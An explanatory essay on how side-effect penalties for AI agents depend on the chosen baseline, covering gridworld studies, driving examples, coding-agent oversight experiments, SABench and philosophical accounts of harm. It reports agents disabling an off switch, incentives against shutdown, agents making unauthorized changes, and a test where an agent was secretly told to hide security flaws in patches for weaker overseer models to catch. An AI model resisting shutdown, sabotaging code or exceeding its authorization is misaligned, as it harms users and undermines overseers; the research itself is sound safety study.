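A 2025 gridworld study, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory*, justified its choice of the stepwise baseline by argument and didn't test the others. Its worlds are based on a Chinese story in which a boy smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. In one, the vat with the trapped person stands on the shortest route to the goal. An agent with no penalty smashed the vat to get through, which rescued the person in 98.7% of episodes. With the side-effect penalty, the rescue rate fell to 0.3%.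 It rose to 99.8% when the researchers added a separate reward for improving the other person's situation.

Switching baselines wouldn't have solved this. In all three baseline worlds, the vat is whole and the person is trapped just before the agent acts, so smashing the vat departs from each of them.

The nearest thing to a recent comparison is *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), which tried four baseline actions in a penalty for language-model agents. It found little difference in how often things went wrong, but its method keeps adjusting the penalty's weight to hold that rate near a chosen target.

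## What counts as doing nothing

Both inaction baselines require the designer to define what counts as the agent doing nothing. This is easy in a gridworld, where the agent can choose a no-op action that leaves it on its square. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Krakovna said that doing nothing is not so well defined in the real world, and that this is a possible obstacle to using such penalties there.

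In a small enough world, an agent can learn what its no-op does. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues trained agents that recorded what happened each time they took the no-op. In states where they had never taken it, the agents assumed that nothing would change. The results were similar to those with an exact model of the no-op. But a self-driving car that made the same assumption, and had never let go of the wheel, would wrongly predict that letting go in the middle of a bend leaves it where it is.

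Outside a gridworld, doing nothing can mean at least four things: the agent sends no command, has been switched off, was never built, or carries on as usual. These lead to very different outcomes for a car, though they hardly differ for a cleaning robot standing in a corner.

### A car on a winding road

Krakovna and colleagues raised the problem at the end of their paper on relative reachability, with the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. The car will crash if the agent takes the no-op at any point, so a stepwise penalty doesn't discourage the agent from spilling coffee in the car.

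Inaction rollouts bring the crash into the comparison. If the agent doesn't steer for a tenth of a second, the car is still in its lane and the coffee is still in its cup, so a comparison over that single step would count a spill. But a rollout repeats the no-op until the car leaves the road and crashes. The coffee ends up spilled whether or not the agent has just spilled it, so the comparison would miss the agent's spill. Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as a better baseline. But following the road is most of a driving agent's task, and they say that such a baseline can be hard to define independently of the task.

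Going back to the start of the journey helps if the car was parked when the agent began, since a parked car stays parked without commands. But Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent may take over from a human driver while the car is moving. In that case, the car can also crash if the agent never acts.

Suppose an agent takes over driving a car on a bend. The car has a backup system that pulls over if the main one is off. The penalty, measured a minute later, is the number of these facts that differ from the initial inaction baseline: whether the coffee is in its cup, whether the car is undamaged and whether the car is driving along the road. The last column counts only losses, meaning spilled coffee or a damaged car.

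| Meaning of doing nothing | Baseline world | Drives carefully | Drives on but spills the coffee | Spills the coffee, losses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sends no command | The car has crashed and the coffee is everywhere | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Someone switched the agent off | The car is parked at the roadside | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Nobody built the agent | The human is still driving | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The agent carries on as usual | The car is following the road | 0 | 1 | 1 |

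If doing nothing means sending no command, careful driving brings a larger penalty than spilling the coffee, and the agent could lower its penalty to 0 by crashing. If the penalty counts only losses, the agent no longer has that reason to crash, but the spill isn't penalized. The last two rows agree only because a human was driving. Without the agent, an owner who can't drive would have stayed at home, so every trip the agent made would count as a change.

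The same difficulty appears in measuring other people's impact. In an online exchange with Krakovna, Shah applied the stepwise baseline to the other drivers on a road. This baseline compares their driving with a world in which they all fall unconscious at the wheel, so they have a huge impact on you simply by continuing to drive. Krakovna replied that under the initial inaction baseline they would never have left their garages. Shah objected that the baseline road would then always be empty, so you would feel the other drivers' impact whenever you couldn't drive at 120 miles an hour. He also asked when a person's inaction is supposed to begin. A driver has no obvious equivalent to the start of a reinforcement learning agent's episode.

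### Default, safe or expected

In these cases, the designer has to decide what the baseline policy should represent. Krakovna and colleagues think it should represent what happens by default, good or bad. The baseline is meant to filter out events that the agent didn't cause, so it doesn't have to be safe or achieve anything, and it shouldn't depend on the task. On LessWrong, where Krakovna posts as Vika, she added that specifying what should happen usually takes human input for each environment, which impact measures are generally meant to avoid.

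This is convincing for events that don't involve the agent. A guest eats the sushi whether or not there is a robot in the flat, and the designer doesn't need an opinion about it. It is less convincing for events that depend on the agent continuing to act. The default behavior of the weather and other people is a fact about the world, but what a car does without commands depends on how its manufacturer designed it. Adding a backup system changes the default and therefore the penalty for spilled coffee, even though the agent and the spill are the same. It is also harder to say that an agent that lets go of the wheel doesn't cause what follows, and moral theories disagree about such omissions. The 2020 paper acknowledges that the right baseline policy may not be obvious and leaves the choice open.

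Lindner and colleagues want the baseline to be a safe policy, one under which the system harms neither its environment nor itself. Doing nothing is often safe, but not for a car on a motorway. An expert could design a policy known to be safe, such as slowing down and pulling over, but Lindner and colleagues warn that designing one can take a long time and isn't always feasible. They consider finding a safe baseline an open problem for every task that needs continuous control, and one that must be solved before these penalties can be used in such tasks.

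A safe baseline closes the coffee loophole, because the coffee survives when the car pulls over. Calling a policy safe requires some knowledge of which outcomes are harmful, but not the full list that the penalty was supposed to spare designers from writing. A driving instructor can tell a pupil to slow down and pull over without listing everything that might go wrong otherwise. But a safe baseline also treats some failures to help as side effects, and the more harm the safe policy prevents, the more of these failures it counts. Suppose the safe policy for a household robot includes throwing away spoiled food. A robot that leaves a guest to eat bad sushi would then receive a penalty for an illness that would have happened without the robot.

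Shah answered that the natural comparison, if there is one, is with what people expected the agent to do. People expect other drivers to drive normally, so normal driving has roughly no impact, while a driver who falls unconscious and causes an accident has a large impact. This matches ordinary speech better than either inaction baseline. However, Shah was describing what people mean by impact and had no strong view on whether this comparison would make a good penalty.

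Krakovna objected that this baseline is also a counterfactual, since someone has to model how the world would have gone if it had met expectations. The baseline also needs a lot of information from people, and a person may have no single expectation. For example, someone surprised by a friend's behaviour may also feel that they should have seen it coming. Shah agreed that there was no clear way to turn his baseline into code. He suspected that there may be no natural baseline at all, because baselines are counterfactuals and counterfactuals are hard. Expectations can also be too low. If passengers are used to a reckless taxi driver, they expect recklessness, and an agent that drove the same way would receive no penalty for it.

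Some evidence suggests that people share a default for cars. In a study described in Lab Manager's *To Crash or Swerve?*, researchers asked participants whether a self-driving car should stay in its lane and brake or swerve, when either might lead to a collision. Participants generally preferred staying and braking, even when this didn't minimize the expected loss. Their default was therefore to brake, rather than to send no command or continue at the same speed. But the study was about emergencies, in which traffic rules already favour one answer, and no such rules cover most of what household robots or office software do.

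In a short comment that included no experiment, Turner suggested first training a "dumber" policy, then using it in place of the no-op at each step of the stepwise baseline. For a car, this policy could be a simple driver that stays in its lane and keeps its distance. Turner hoped it would help encode what should normally happen, and that the penalized agent would improve on it. This would remove the crash from the baseline without requiring an expert to write rules for every bend. However, the simple driver would have to learn from a reward or from examples, and the agent would not be penalized for sharing any bad habits the driver learned, such as speeding.

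### Interference is relative to the default

The baseline policy is also part of the formal definition of interference. When Krakovna and colleagues test for interference with a task reward of zero, only the auxiliary reward $r_{\text{aux}}$ is left, which is whatever the designer adds to discourage side effects. The value of a policy $\pi$ from the starting state is then

$$W_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_{\text{aux}}(s_k)\right]$$

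If $\pi'$ is the baseline policy, there is an interference incentive when some policy $\pi$ has $W_\pi(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0)$.

In their two-state world, the agent can stay in state 0 or move to state 1 for good, and the auxiliary reward is for being able to reach the next goal. Let the two goals be equally likely, let $\gamma = 0.9$ and give the auxiliary reward a weight of 1. The reward at the first step is the same for both policies, so it can be left out:

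- An agent that stays can reach state 0 at once, which is worth 1, and state 1 in one step, which is worth 0.9. The average is 0.95. Summed over all later steps with discounting, this comes to $0.9 \times 0.95 = 0.855$.
- An agent that moves can reach only state 1. The average is 0.5, and the sum is $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$.

Staying scores higher than moving, so the agent has an interference incentive if the baseline policy is moving. If the baseline policy is staying, no other policy scores higher, and the agent has no such incentive. The world, the agent and the rewards are the same in both cases.

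Adding the imaginary reference agent, which follows the baseline policy, changes the scores:

| Policy | No reference agent | Reference agent moves | Reference agent stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | **0.855** | 0.405 | **0.855** |
| Move | 0.45 | **0.45** | 0.405 |

Krakovna and colleagues prove that in every deterministic world, an agent compared with a reference agent does best by following the reference agent's policy, whatever that policy is. The reward for a goal is $\gamma^{\max(n,\,n')}$, where $n$ and $n'$ are the numbers of steps the agent and the reference agent need to reach it, so the reward is never more than $\gamma^{n'}$. An agent that follows the reference agent's policy is always in the same state as the reference agent. It therefore gets exactly $\gamma^{n'}$ for every goal at every step, and no other policy can do better.

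The proof holds whether or not the baseline policy is good. Suppose an agent controls a moving car and has no task. If the baseline policy is to send no command, no behaviour scores higher than letting the car crash. If the baseline policy is to pull over, no behaviour scores higher than pulling over. A designer can therefore test a proposed baseline by asking whether the agent should behave that way when it has nothing to do. Standing still passes this test for the sushi robot, but sending no command fails it for the car, and the designer needs some view of how cars ought to behave to see this.

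### Agents that edit files and answer people

Software agents built on language models have no clear equivalent of staying in place. Suppose one is renaming a function that appears in forty files and has changed twenty of them. If it stops there, the program won't run. Under a stepwise baseline with rollouts, that broken program is now the default, much like a car leaving the road when no one steers. Reverting to the last saved version would repair the program, but treating that as doing nothing amounts to using the starting-state baseline, and it would also discard any changes a colleague had made in the meantime.

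Not replying has consequences too when a person is waiting. Suppose a traveller asks a booking assistant at 11 p.m. to cancel a hotel room before a fee applies at midnight. If doing nothing means not replying, the traveller pays the fee in the baseline world, so an assistant that asked needless questions until midnight would receive no penalty for the fee. If the baseline is the prompt cancellation the traveller expected, the assistant would be penalised for it.

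Overman and Bayati had to choose a baseline for such agents. Their method gives each possible action a score for usefulness and subtracts a penalty based on the opinions of several weaker models, called overseers:

$$U(s, a) - \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|q_i(s, a) - q_i(s, a_0)\big|$$

Here $U$ is the usefulness score, $q_i$ is the score from overseer $i$, and $a_0$ is the baseline action. Under their definition, $a_0$ can be doing nothing, the least harmful action on some known measure, or the action on which the overseers' scores vary least. They assume that the action the designer picks causes no loss, which restates Lindner and colleagues' answer as a condition.

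In their coding test, an agent wrote three patches for each of 300 real software issues, using up to 4, 8 or 12 rounds of tool calls. The baseline, $a_0$, was the shortest patch, which was still a small piece of work. About half the time, the researchers secretly told the agent to hide a security flaw in the longest patch. Always choosing the shortest patch fixed 12% of the issues and never introduced a planted flaw, while always choosing the longest fixed 29% and introduced a flaw 55% of the time. The shortest patch was safe from planted flaws because the researchers never asked for one in it, but a hurried patch from a real agent could contain mistakes.

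The choice of baseline matters because the penalty uses absolute differences, so an agent with a poor baseline is penalized for improving on it. Suppose the baseline is the shortest patch, and ten overseers each score it at 0.8. A longer patch receives a penalty of 2 whether they each score it at 0.6 or at 1.

Overman and Bayati also tested their method on text adventure games, which lack a no-op because the story waits for the player to choose. There the baseline was the option with the fewest ethical violations, and an action counted as a loss only if it had more violations than the baseline. If the options are to lie, or to lie and steal, then lying is the baseline and its loss is 0. This rule avoids blaming the agent when every option is bad, but it also makes "safe" relative to the options the game offers. The model that played the game also judged, in separate calls, which option had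 the fewest violations, using a list of 13 kinds of violation.

Overman and Bayati then compared four ways of choosing the baseline in the coding test: the shortest patch, the patch with the lowest penalty, the patch whose lowest overseer score was highest, and the patch with the highest average score. The target was to let a planted flaw through 10% of the time, and the four gave rates between 9.8% and 11.1%. Because the method adjusts $\lambda$ to hold that rate steady, the similar rates are little evidence that the baselines are equally good, and the comparison doesn't include how many issues the agent fixed. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that specifying a baseline is not trivial in some domains.

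### Comparing with what the user allowed

Many tests for unrequested changes by language-model agents avoid defining inaction. *Task Success Is Not Enough* describes two older benchmarks that, like Agent-Diff, evaluate the end result: τ-bench compares a database's final state with the expected one, and AppWorld runs tests on the final state and checks for unexpected modifications. The paper's own benchmark, SABench, compares the agent's changes with a list of those the user authorized.

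An inaction baseline would work badly for SABench's tasks. Suppose a user asks an agent to reply to a customer about an outage, and the agent also comments on an internal ticket. Neither the reply nor the comment would exist if the agent had done nothing, so the baseline would not distinguish them. SABench's list does, because it includes the reply but not the comment. Across 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks and 11 models, 15.2% of runs included a change outside the list, as did 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal.

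When a request is ambiguous, the baseline is again inaction. In one task, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about the third-quarter plan, but there are two with the same subject. For such tasks the list of allowed changes is empty, so any change the agent makes before asking counts as a violation. In effect, SABench treats a clarifying question as the no-op. The models made a change before asking in 38.8% of these runs, although they had been instructed to ask if a request was ambiguous.

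This is a reasonable choice for an email the agent can't unsend, but questions take up the user's time, and an agent that always asked would never do any damage, so the researchers also track unnecessary questions. When they gave three models a policy of confirming first, unauthorized changes fell by 52% to 71%, and the share of tasks completed fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. SABench doesn't simulate the rest of the conversation, so its results would not include the traveller waiting at five to midnight.

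The boundary also depends on judgement. Three people who had not worked on the benchmark reviewed a sample of the agents' changes without seeing its verdicts. They reached a clear majority on 78 changes and agreed with the benchmark on 72 of them, but on some others no majority formed. They thought a question was necessary in 10 of 13 tasks that the benchmark treats as ambiguous. Counting only changes visible outside the workspace halves the overall rate to 7.6%.

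SABench doesn't cover agents that edit code. The researchers say that covering them would require rules about which files and paths an agent may change, and a way to extract its changes from the edited files. In the case of the half-finished renaming, such rules would permit every edit the agent had made. Only the separate check on whether the agent had completed the task would show that stopping there had broken the program.

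## Moving the value judgment to other parts of the penalty

Krakovna wants the baseline to represent what happens by default, whether good or bad. A designer who accepts this has to put the value judgment in the task reward, the deviation measure, or the answers of people the agent consults instead. Each option can correct some of the mistakes described so far, but they differ in how much of the judgment they leave to the baseline.

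### Rewarding every state in which the task is done

Krakovna's post proposes giving the reward at every step instead of once, to stop an agent under the initial inaction baseline from putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. The agent gets a reward of 1 in each state where the vase is intact, or off the belt, and 0 in every other state.

The agent will rescue the vase only if the reward for each step the vase stays safe exceeds the penalty for that step. If the saved vase adds 2 to the penalty at each step, the agent gains a net 3 per step with a reward of 5 but loses 1 per step with a reward of 1.

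The proposal also works for the owner who thinks the vase is rubbish and only wants the belt cleaned. The designer rewards a clean belt, and the penalty gives the agent a reason to put the vase back afterwards. The designer uses the same baseline for both owners and changes only the reward.

Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to preserve the task's good effects may also be large enough to outweigh the penalty for bad ones. For example, a robot that pumps out a cellar might have the flooded cellar as its baseline. The dry floor, the working boiler and other wanted effects add 3 to the penalty each hour, so the robot will let the water back in unless the hourly reward for a dry cellar is more than 3. If the only place to pump the water is a neighbour's garden, the hourly penalty rises to 4. The robot then stops pumping if the reward is 3.5, but floods the garden if it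 is 5. To choose a reward between 3 and 4, the designer has to know how much of the penalty comes from wanted effects, which is close to having a list of them.

They also point out that many tasks, such as collecting taxi fares, have no finished state to reward. Their last objection concerns shutdown. An agent that has already collected its only reward loses nothing if someone switches it off, but one that earns a net 3 per step with 18 steps left would lose 54, even though the vase would stay safe without it.

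Their alternative, which uses a causal graph to protect the goal's effects, needs no continuing reward. But the designer still has to name the goal, which is "vase safe" for one owner and "belt clean" for the other.

Both proposals move the judgment about the task's own effects into the task specification, which is reasonable because the designer has to specify the task anyway. But everything the task reward omits still depends on the baseline. If a robot's task is to fetch a parcel, the reward for fetching it gives the robot no reason to stop a guest from eating spoiled sushi.

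### Losses, gains and weights

The deviation measure could cover such effects. Krakovna and colleagues write relative reachability, attainable utility and similar measures in one general form:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(s'_t) - V_x(s_t)\big)$$

Here $x$ ranges over states to reach or goals to pursue, $V_x$ is how well the agent could do at $x$, and $w_x$ is a weight. The function $f$ determines which differences count: $f(d) = \max(d, 0)$ counts only losses, while $f(d) = |d|$ counts both losses and gains.

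In the experiments by Turner and colleagues, counting gains as well as losses changed the result only in the shutdown test. An agent penalized only for losses disabled the off switch but behaved well in the other four worlds. Counting gains can also discourage beneficial actions. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and finds a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost. It should do so, but a penalty on every change gives it a reason not to.

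The choice of $f$ also determines how much the baseline matters. Suppose the measure tracks a guest's health, which is 10 at the start and will be 4 if the guest eats the spoiled sushi. The robot can leave the sushi or take it away:

| What the measure counts | Starting state: leave it | Starting state: take it | Initial inaction: leave it | Initial inaction: take it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses only | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
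| Every change | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Losses minus gains | 6 | 0 | 0 | −6 |

If only losses count, the initial inaction baseline gives the robot no reason to help. If every change counts, it gives the robot a reason to let the guest fall ill. In the last row, where $f(d) = d$, taking the sushi is better by 6 under either baseline. Neither baseline state depends on what the robot does, so $V_x(s'_t)$ is the same for every plan and drops out of the comparison, provided that the robot can't change how long the episode lasts. (The stepwise baseline doesn't drop out in this way, because it depends on the robot's earlier actions.)

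So a designer can remove the judgment from these two baselines by letting gains cancel losses. But the robot then has a reason to improve the guest's health wherever it can, and no particular reason to leave things alone. The designer must again write down what people value, and a mistake in that score could lead the robot to make large changes in the wrong direction.

Weights are a less drastic way to bring in values. Lindner and colleagues use the example of a chemical plant to show why a measure needs them. The AI earns reward for production and loses reward for the mass of waste it releases, measured against an idle plant. Suppose one reaction gives off ten tonnes of oxygen and another gives off one tonne of poison, with the same output. The AI chooses the poison however large the penalty is, unless it is so large that the AI shuts the plant down. Changing the baseline doesn't help, because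 all three baselines leave out the waste that the plant is about to release. If oxygen has a weight of 0 and poison a weight of 100, the AI chooses the oxygen reaction. Chemists can identify the poison, but to set its weight, somebody has to decide how much a dead river matters compared with a tonne of product.

Equal weights aren't neutral either. A room with a vase that is either intact or broken and a lamp with five brightness settings has ten possible states. Under relative reachability without discounting, breaking the vase makes five of them unreachable, a deviation of 0.5. Jamming the lamp at one setting makes eight unreachable, a deviation of 0.8. Jamming the lamp gets the higher deviation only because the designer described the lamp in more detail. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people value some states much more than others, and suggest learning the weights from human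 feedback.

However, no weight can recover a difference that the baseline has removed. If a car would crash under the no-op, its coffee spills in the baseline too, so spilling it makes a difference of 0, which stays 0 at any weight. A change counts only if it departs from the baseline and has a nonzero weight. The designer therefore has to decide twice which changes matter, once in choosing the baseline and once in choosing the measure, and get both right.

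### Pigeons, cats and pedestrians

Armstrong and Krakovna's disagreement about the pedestrian and the pigeon led to a longer exchange, under her post, about how much information about human values a measure needs. Koen Holtman asked about an agent that must drive over either one person, some number of pigeons or some number of cats. People have very particular ideas about how these lives compare, and he doubted that anyone could reproduce them by tuning constants in a formula for lost options.

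Turner answered that impact measures have two purposes. One is to stop a very capable AI from seizing power, and he thought a clean solution to this wouldn't need information about meaning. The other is to prevent ordinary side effects, such as running over ten cats instead of two pigeons. He thought designers could make a lot of progress on this without such information, but not solve it completely. Some effects matter only because of what people value, and others, such as a vase breaking on the other side of the planet, are too far away to reduce the agent's own options.

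Krakovna hoped agents could learn the necessary information by observing how people have arranged the world. Holtman replied that this still brings in human values indirectly. If the penalty depends on whether the owner presses a "do not like" button, it draws on everything in the owner's head. He added that even a plain starting-state baseline isn't free of values, because in the real world a penalty for departing from the existing state also encodes a huge amount of information about human values.

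There is a good reason to keep estimates of human values out of a side-effect penalty. The penalty is a safeguard for when the designer has got the reward wrong, and if both rely on the same estimate, one error can defeat both. But a penalty is hard to define without any such estimate. The post *simplified preferences needed simplified preferences* argues that a designer has to mark some descriptions of the world as important and decide what counts as a small change to them. Every change is irreversible in some respect, so a designer who protects vases and ignores the room's convection currents has already used human values.

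Armstrong (2019) made a similar point in *Reversible changes*, arguing that whether a robot may kick over a bucket of water depends on what the water means to somebody. Turner thought this framing was wrong because it assumes too much about how a solution must work. In 2021, Krakovna said on the AXRP podcast that a measure probably couldn't be both independent of human values and useful, and credited Shah with the point.

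### Asking people what may change

If the penalty needs human values, the agent could ask for them. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides the features of a world, such as the state of a carpet or the position of a box, into free, locked and unknown. The agent may change free features but not locked ones, and it treats unknown features as locked until the user says they are free.

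Asking about every feature would exhaust the user's patience. In their example, a robot has to reach a switch, and the quickest route dirties a carpet. It chooses its question as follows:

1. It finds the best plan on the assumption that it may change every unknown feature. This plan crosses the carpet.
2. It locks the carpet and plans again, which leads it to move a box and open a door. It continues in this way until no new features turn up, and ignores any feature that no plan would change.
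3. For each question it could ask, it calculates how much it might lose by not having asked a better one, and picks the question with the smallest worst case.

Suppose the safe route takes ten steps, the route that moves a box takes seven, and the route over the carpet takes four. The robot may ask about one feature. If it asks about the box, it loses at most six steps, by taking the safe route when it could have crossed the carpet. If it asks about the carpet, it loses at most three, by taking the safe route when it could have moved the box, so it asks about the carpet.

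In 1,500 simulated grids with ten carpets each, this method always matched an exhaustive search and took much less time. Its advantage over simpler methods was greatest when it could ask about four of ten relevant carpets. No people took part, so the experiments show how well the agent chooses questions but not how well people would answer them. Zhang and colleagues' later *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* covers cases where the agent knows of no safe plan. The agent then asks about as few side effects as possible until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

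The user's answers can be more precise than any baseline. Zhang and colleagues let the user answer that the agent may change a feature, such as whether a door is open, if it restores the feature by the end. With this answer, the agent has to close the door, which the stepwise baseline fails to achieve.

But the method still has a baseline. A feature counts as changed when it differs from its starting value, whoever changed it. If the sushi is locked, the robot may not enter any state in which the guest has eaten it, so it may only follow plans that stop the guest. The user can prevent this by declaring the sushi free, but then the robot may take it too. Krakovna and colleagues add that such methods aren't general, because someone must first describe the world as a list of features.

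Lindner and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, so that a high penalty prompts the agent to ask the user instead of simply discouraging the action. The user then judges each change the agent asks about, but the baseline still defines what counts as a change, and so affects which changes the user hears about. For example, the agent would never ask about spilled coffee in the car that crashes by default.

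### Protecting other people's options

A user may also permit a change that harms somebody else. In *Be Considerate*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022) object that earlier penalties measure only what the agent can still do. Their agent receives an extra reward when it finishes, $\alpha_2 F(s')$ before discounting, where $s'$ is the state it leaves behind, $F$ is how well others could do from there, and $\alpha_2$ is a "caring coefficient". In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) likewise define negative side effects by how they affect other agents' ability to act.

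In simulated kitchens, Alamdari and colleagues compared their agent with one that had no extra reward and one that protected only its own future abilities. Each pair below gives the extra steps for the first agent and then for the next one to use the kitchen:

| Task | No extra reward | Own abilities | Other agent's abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad: close the fridge | 0, can't cook | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
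| Peanut: the next agent has an allergy | 0, can't cook | 1, can't cook | 2, 0 |
| Salt: the next agent is short | 0, can't cook | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies: preheat the oven | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

The agent that considered only itself cleaned up the peanuts but didn't disinfect the kitchen, and put the salt on a shelf that suited a tall cook. These results are good evidence that it matters whose abilities a measure tracks. They don't test baselines, because neither extra reward used one, and the considerate agent knew exactly what the next agent wanted.

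With several people, the designer has to decide how to add up their interests. Alamdari and colleagues tried three rules on an agent that has to leave a doll somewhere for five others and possibly itself:

- The average of everyone's prospects led it to leave the doll near the majority.
- The prospects of whoever was worst off led it to shorten the longest distance anyone had to walk.
- A rule that counts losses from the starting state, but not gains, led it to leave the doll where it was, because moving it would have made things worse for one agent.

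Only the last rule has a baseline, and Alamdari and colleagues leave other baselines to future work. Under the first two, the designer doesn't make the value judgment by choosing a baseline, but has to supply everyone's interests and a rule for combining them. These two rules give the agent a reason to help people as well as to avoid harming them.

The caring coefficients matter just as much. In another test, a garden lies on the shortest path to an exit, and its owner loses 20 whenever someone walks through. An agent with a coefficient of 0 for the owner crosses the garden, and one with a coefficient of 1 walks around it. At 10, the agent counts each trespass as a loss of 200, so it accepts a loss of 50 to build a fence, which also forces a third agent to take the long way round.

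Alamdari and colleagues' 2021 preprint of *Be Considerate* calculates such thresholds for two agents who work at the same time and need the same key. Returning the key lowers the first agent's result by 1 and raises the second's by 90, so the first agent returns it once its coefficient for the second exceeds 1/90. If the coefficient exceeds 1, the first agent lets the second use the key first, which lowers its own result by 8 and raises the second's by 8. The total is the same in either order, so the coefficient affects only which agent waits.

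Using these numbers means assuming that one agent's points are worth the same as another's. Alamdari and colleagues admit that different agents may gain rewards on very different scales, and that suitable coefficients may be hard to find. They also note that an agent can postpone the penalty for harming others by never finishing its task, though they prove that it will finish if it gets a negative reward at every step, doesn't discount the future and can always still finish. In *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) suggest giving more weight to people who are worse off, or letting the members of a group vote on a shared set of values. Both require a decision about fairness that facts about the agent's impact can't settle.

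Someone must also decide who is on the list. The 2021 preprint includes the climate and waterways among the others an agent should consider, while the 2022 paper focuses on other agents, especially people. It gives the example of a deer that might eat the plants in a vegetable garden, and suggests that the agent could give the deer's option a negative weight and build a fence, which protects the gardener's options at the expense of the deer's.

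## Baselines in theories of harm, coercion and law

Deciding whose options an agent should protect raises the older question of what it means to harm someone. Most philosophers answer that you harm people by leaving them worse off, and then have to say worse off than what. Their main candidates resemble the baselines in side-effect penalties. But philosophers and courts usually judge an act that has already happened, whereas a penalty is a training signal that influences which act an agent chooses. A baseline that works well for one of these purposes can work badly for the other.

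### Worse off than before

The simplest comparison is with the person's earlier condition. As Immerman states it in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, an act harms you if it leaves you worse off than you were before. This is the starting-state baseline when applied to a whole episode, and the variant that compares with the current state when applied to a single action.

Immerman gives the counterexample of a patient who is getting steadily worse. A doctor's treatment slows the decline, but the patient still ends up worse off than before, so on a before-and-after comparison the doctor has harmed him. Immerman concludes that a good baseline must hold constant outside factors such as the disease, as medical researchers do when they compare treated patients with untreated ones.

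This is a strong objection to a verdict, but not to a penalty. Suppose the patient's health is 10 at the start and will be 6 if the doctor treats him or 3 if she doesn't. A starting-state penalty for lost health is 4 with treatment and 7 without, so it gives her a reason to treat him. It would be unfair to blame her for the 4, but an agent in training responds only to the difference between its options' penalties.

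The earlier-condition comparison still has defenders. In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh (2022) argues that it is more plausible than the better-known comparison with what would otherwise have happened.

### Preemption

On the rival counterfactual comparative account, an act harms you if you would have been better off without it. This is the most popular theory of harm and the closest to the inaction baselines. It handles the declining patient well, but it has trouble with preemption, where a second cause would otherwise have done the same damage or worse.

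*Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (Perry, 2003) discusses a Wisconsin court case in which two separately started fires merged and burned down a house. On the counterfactual account, neither person who lit a fire did harm, because the other fire alone would still have destroyed the house. Perry prefers the historical test, under which both did harm because each person's act contributed to making the owner worse off than before.

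The two robots ordered to fell the same orchard raise the same problem. Here, though, the historical test works better for judging harm than for training an agent. The house is gone by the end whether or not the first person lights a fire, so a starting-state penalty for losing the house is the same either way and doesn't discourage lighting the fire.

In another case that Perry takes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, a careless taxi driver causes an accident, and the passenger breaks a leg and misses a flight. The plane then crashes, killing everyone aboard. The passenger is better off than if the driver had been careful. Perry separates the question of harm from the question of compensation, and the law can use a different baseline for each. Whether the driver harmed the passenger depends on the passenger's condition before the accident, while the right compensation often depends on what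 would have happened without the wrong.

Sometimes the second cause is the same person. Immerman discusses a man who chokes a philosopher in a rage, and who would have dismembered him if anger management hadn't taught him some restraint. The choking left the philosopher better off than the dismemberment would have. Immerman instead compares the choking with the man doing nothing to the philosopher, who would then have been unhurt. *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem* adds a case with the opposite error. Someone cheers up a sad friend with kind words, and would otherwise have taken her out for a meal, which she would have liked even more. The kind words count as harm compared with the meal, but not compared with doing nothing.

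This is almost the no-op of a formal model. Immerman also specifies that the person does nothing only during the period of the act, which makes the comparison close to the stepwise inaction baseline. Suppose someone poisons your drink, changes their mind and knocks the glass from your hand, hurting you slightly. Immerman counts the knock as a benefit, because you would otherwise have drunk the poison. That is a sensible judgment of the knock, but a stepwise penalty that counts only losses would give the poisoner no reason to knock the glass away, just as it gives a robot no reason to close a door it has opened. The initial inaction baseline would give the poisoner a reason, because it compares the outcome with a world in which nobody poisoned the drink.

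Immerman also considers comparing an act with the "moral minimum", where people fulfil their obligations and do no more. This resembles Lindner and colleagues' proposal of a safe baseline policy. Immerman rejects it because of cases such as a parent throwing a rock at a dog to stop it attacking a toddler. The parent was obliged to throw the rock, so the dog is no worse off than under the moral minimum, but the rock plainly harmed it. If the act is compared with doing nothing, the injury counts as harm, and the parent can still have been right to cause it. But neglect then no longer counts as harm, and Immerman accepts that someone who ignores a drowning niece does something terribly wrong without harming her. A designer who chooses the same baseline for a childminding robot has to put the duty to rescue in the task reward, because the penalty won't cover failures to rescue.

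### Omission

The other standard objection, from Ben Bradley's *Doing Away with Harm* (2012), is that the counterfactual account counts merely failing to benefit someone as harming them. In Bradley's example, Batman buys golf clubs to give to Robin, but the Joker persuades him to keep them. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman has harmed him, which Bradley finds implausible. He thinks preemption and omission are such serious problems that moral theory should stop using the notion of harm.

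Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, accepts the conclusion that Bradley finds implausible, that Batman's change of mind harms Robin, though only a little. The Joker harms Robin by preventing a benefit, which he does only by persuading Batman to change his mind. If the persuasion harms Robin because of this effect, so does the change of mind. Hanna suspects that people resist this conclusion because they are more willing to call an act harmful when they think it is wrong. He warns against building that tendency into the definition of harm, since a falling boulder can harm someone without any wrongdoing.

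A no-op baseline gives the same verdict as Bradley, because Batman keeps the clubs by doing nothing. But if he had already told his butler to deliver them in the morning, he would have to act to keep them, by canceling the order, and Robin would have the clubs in the baseline. The baseline therefore counts Robin's loss as a change only in the second version, although he loses the same benefit in both.

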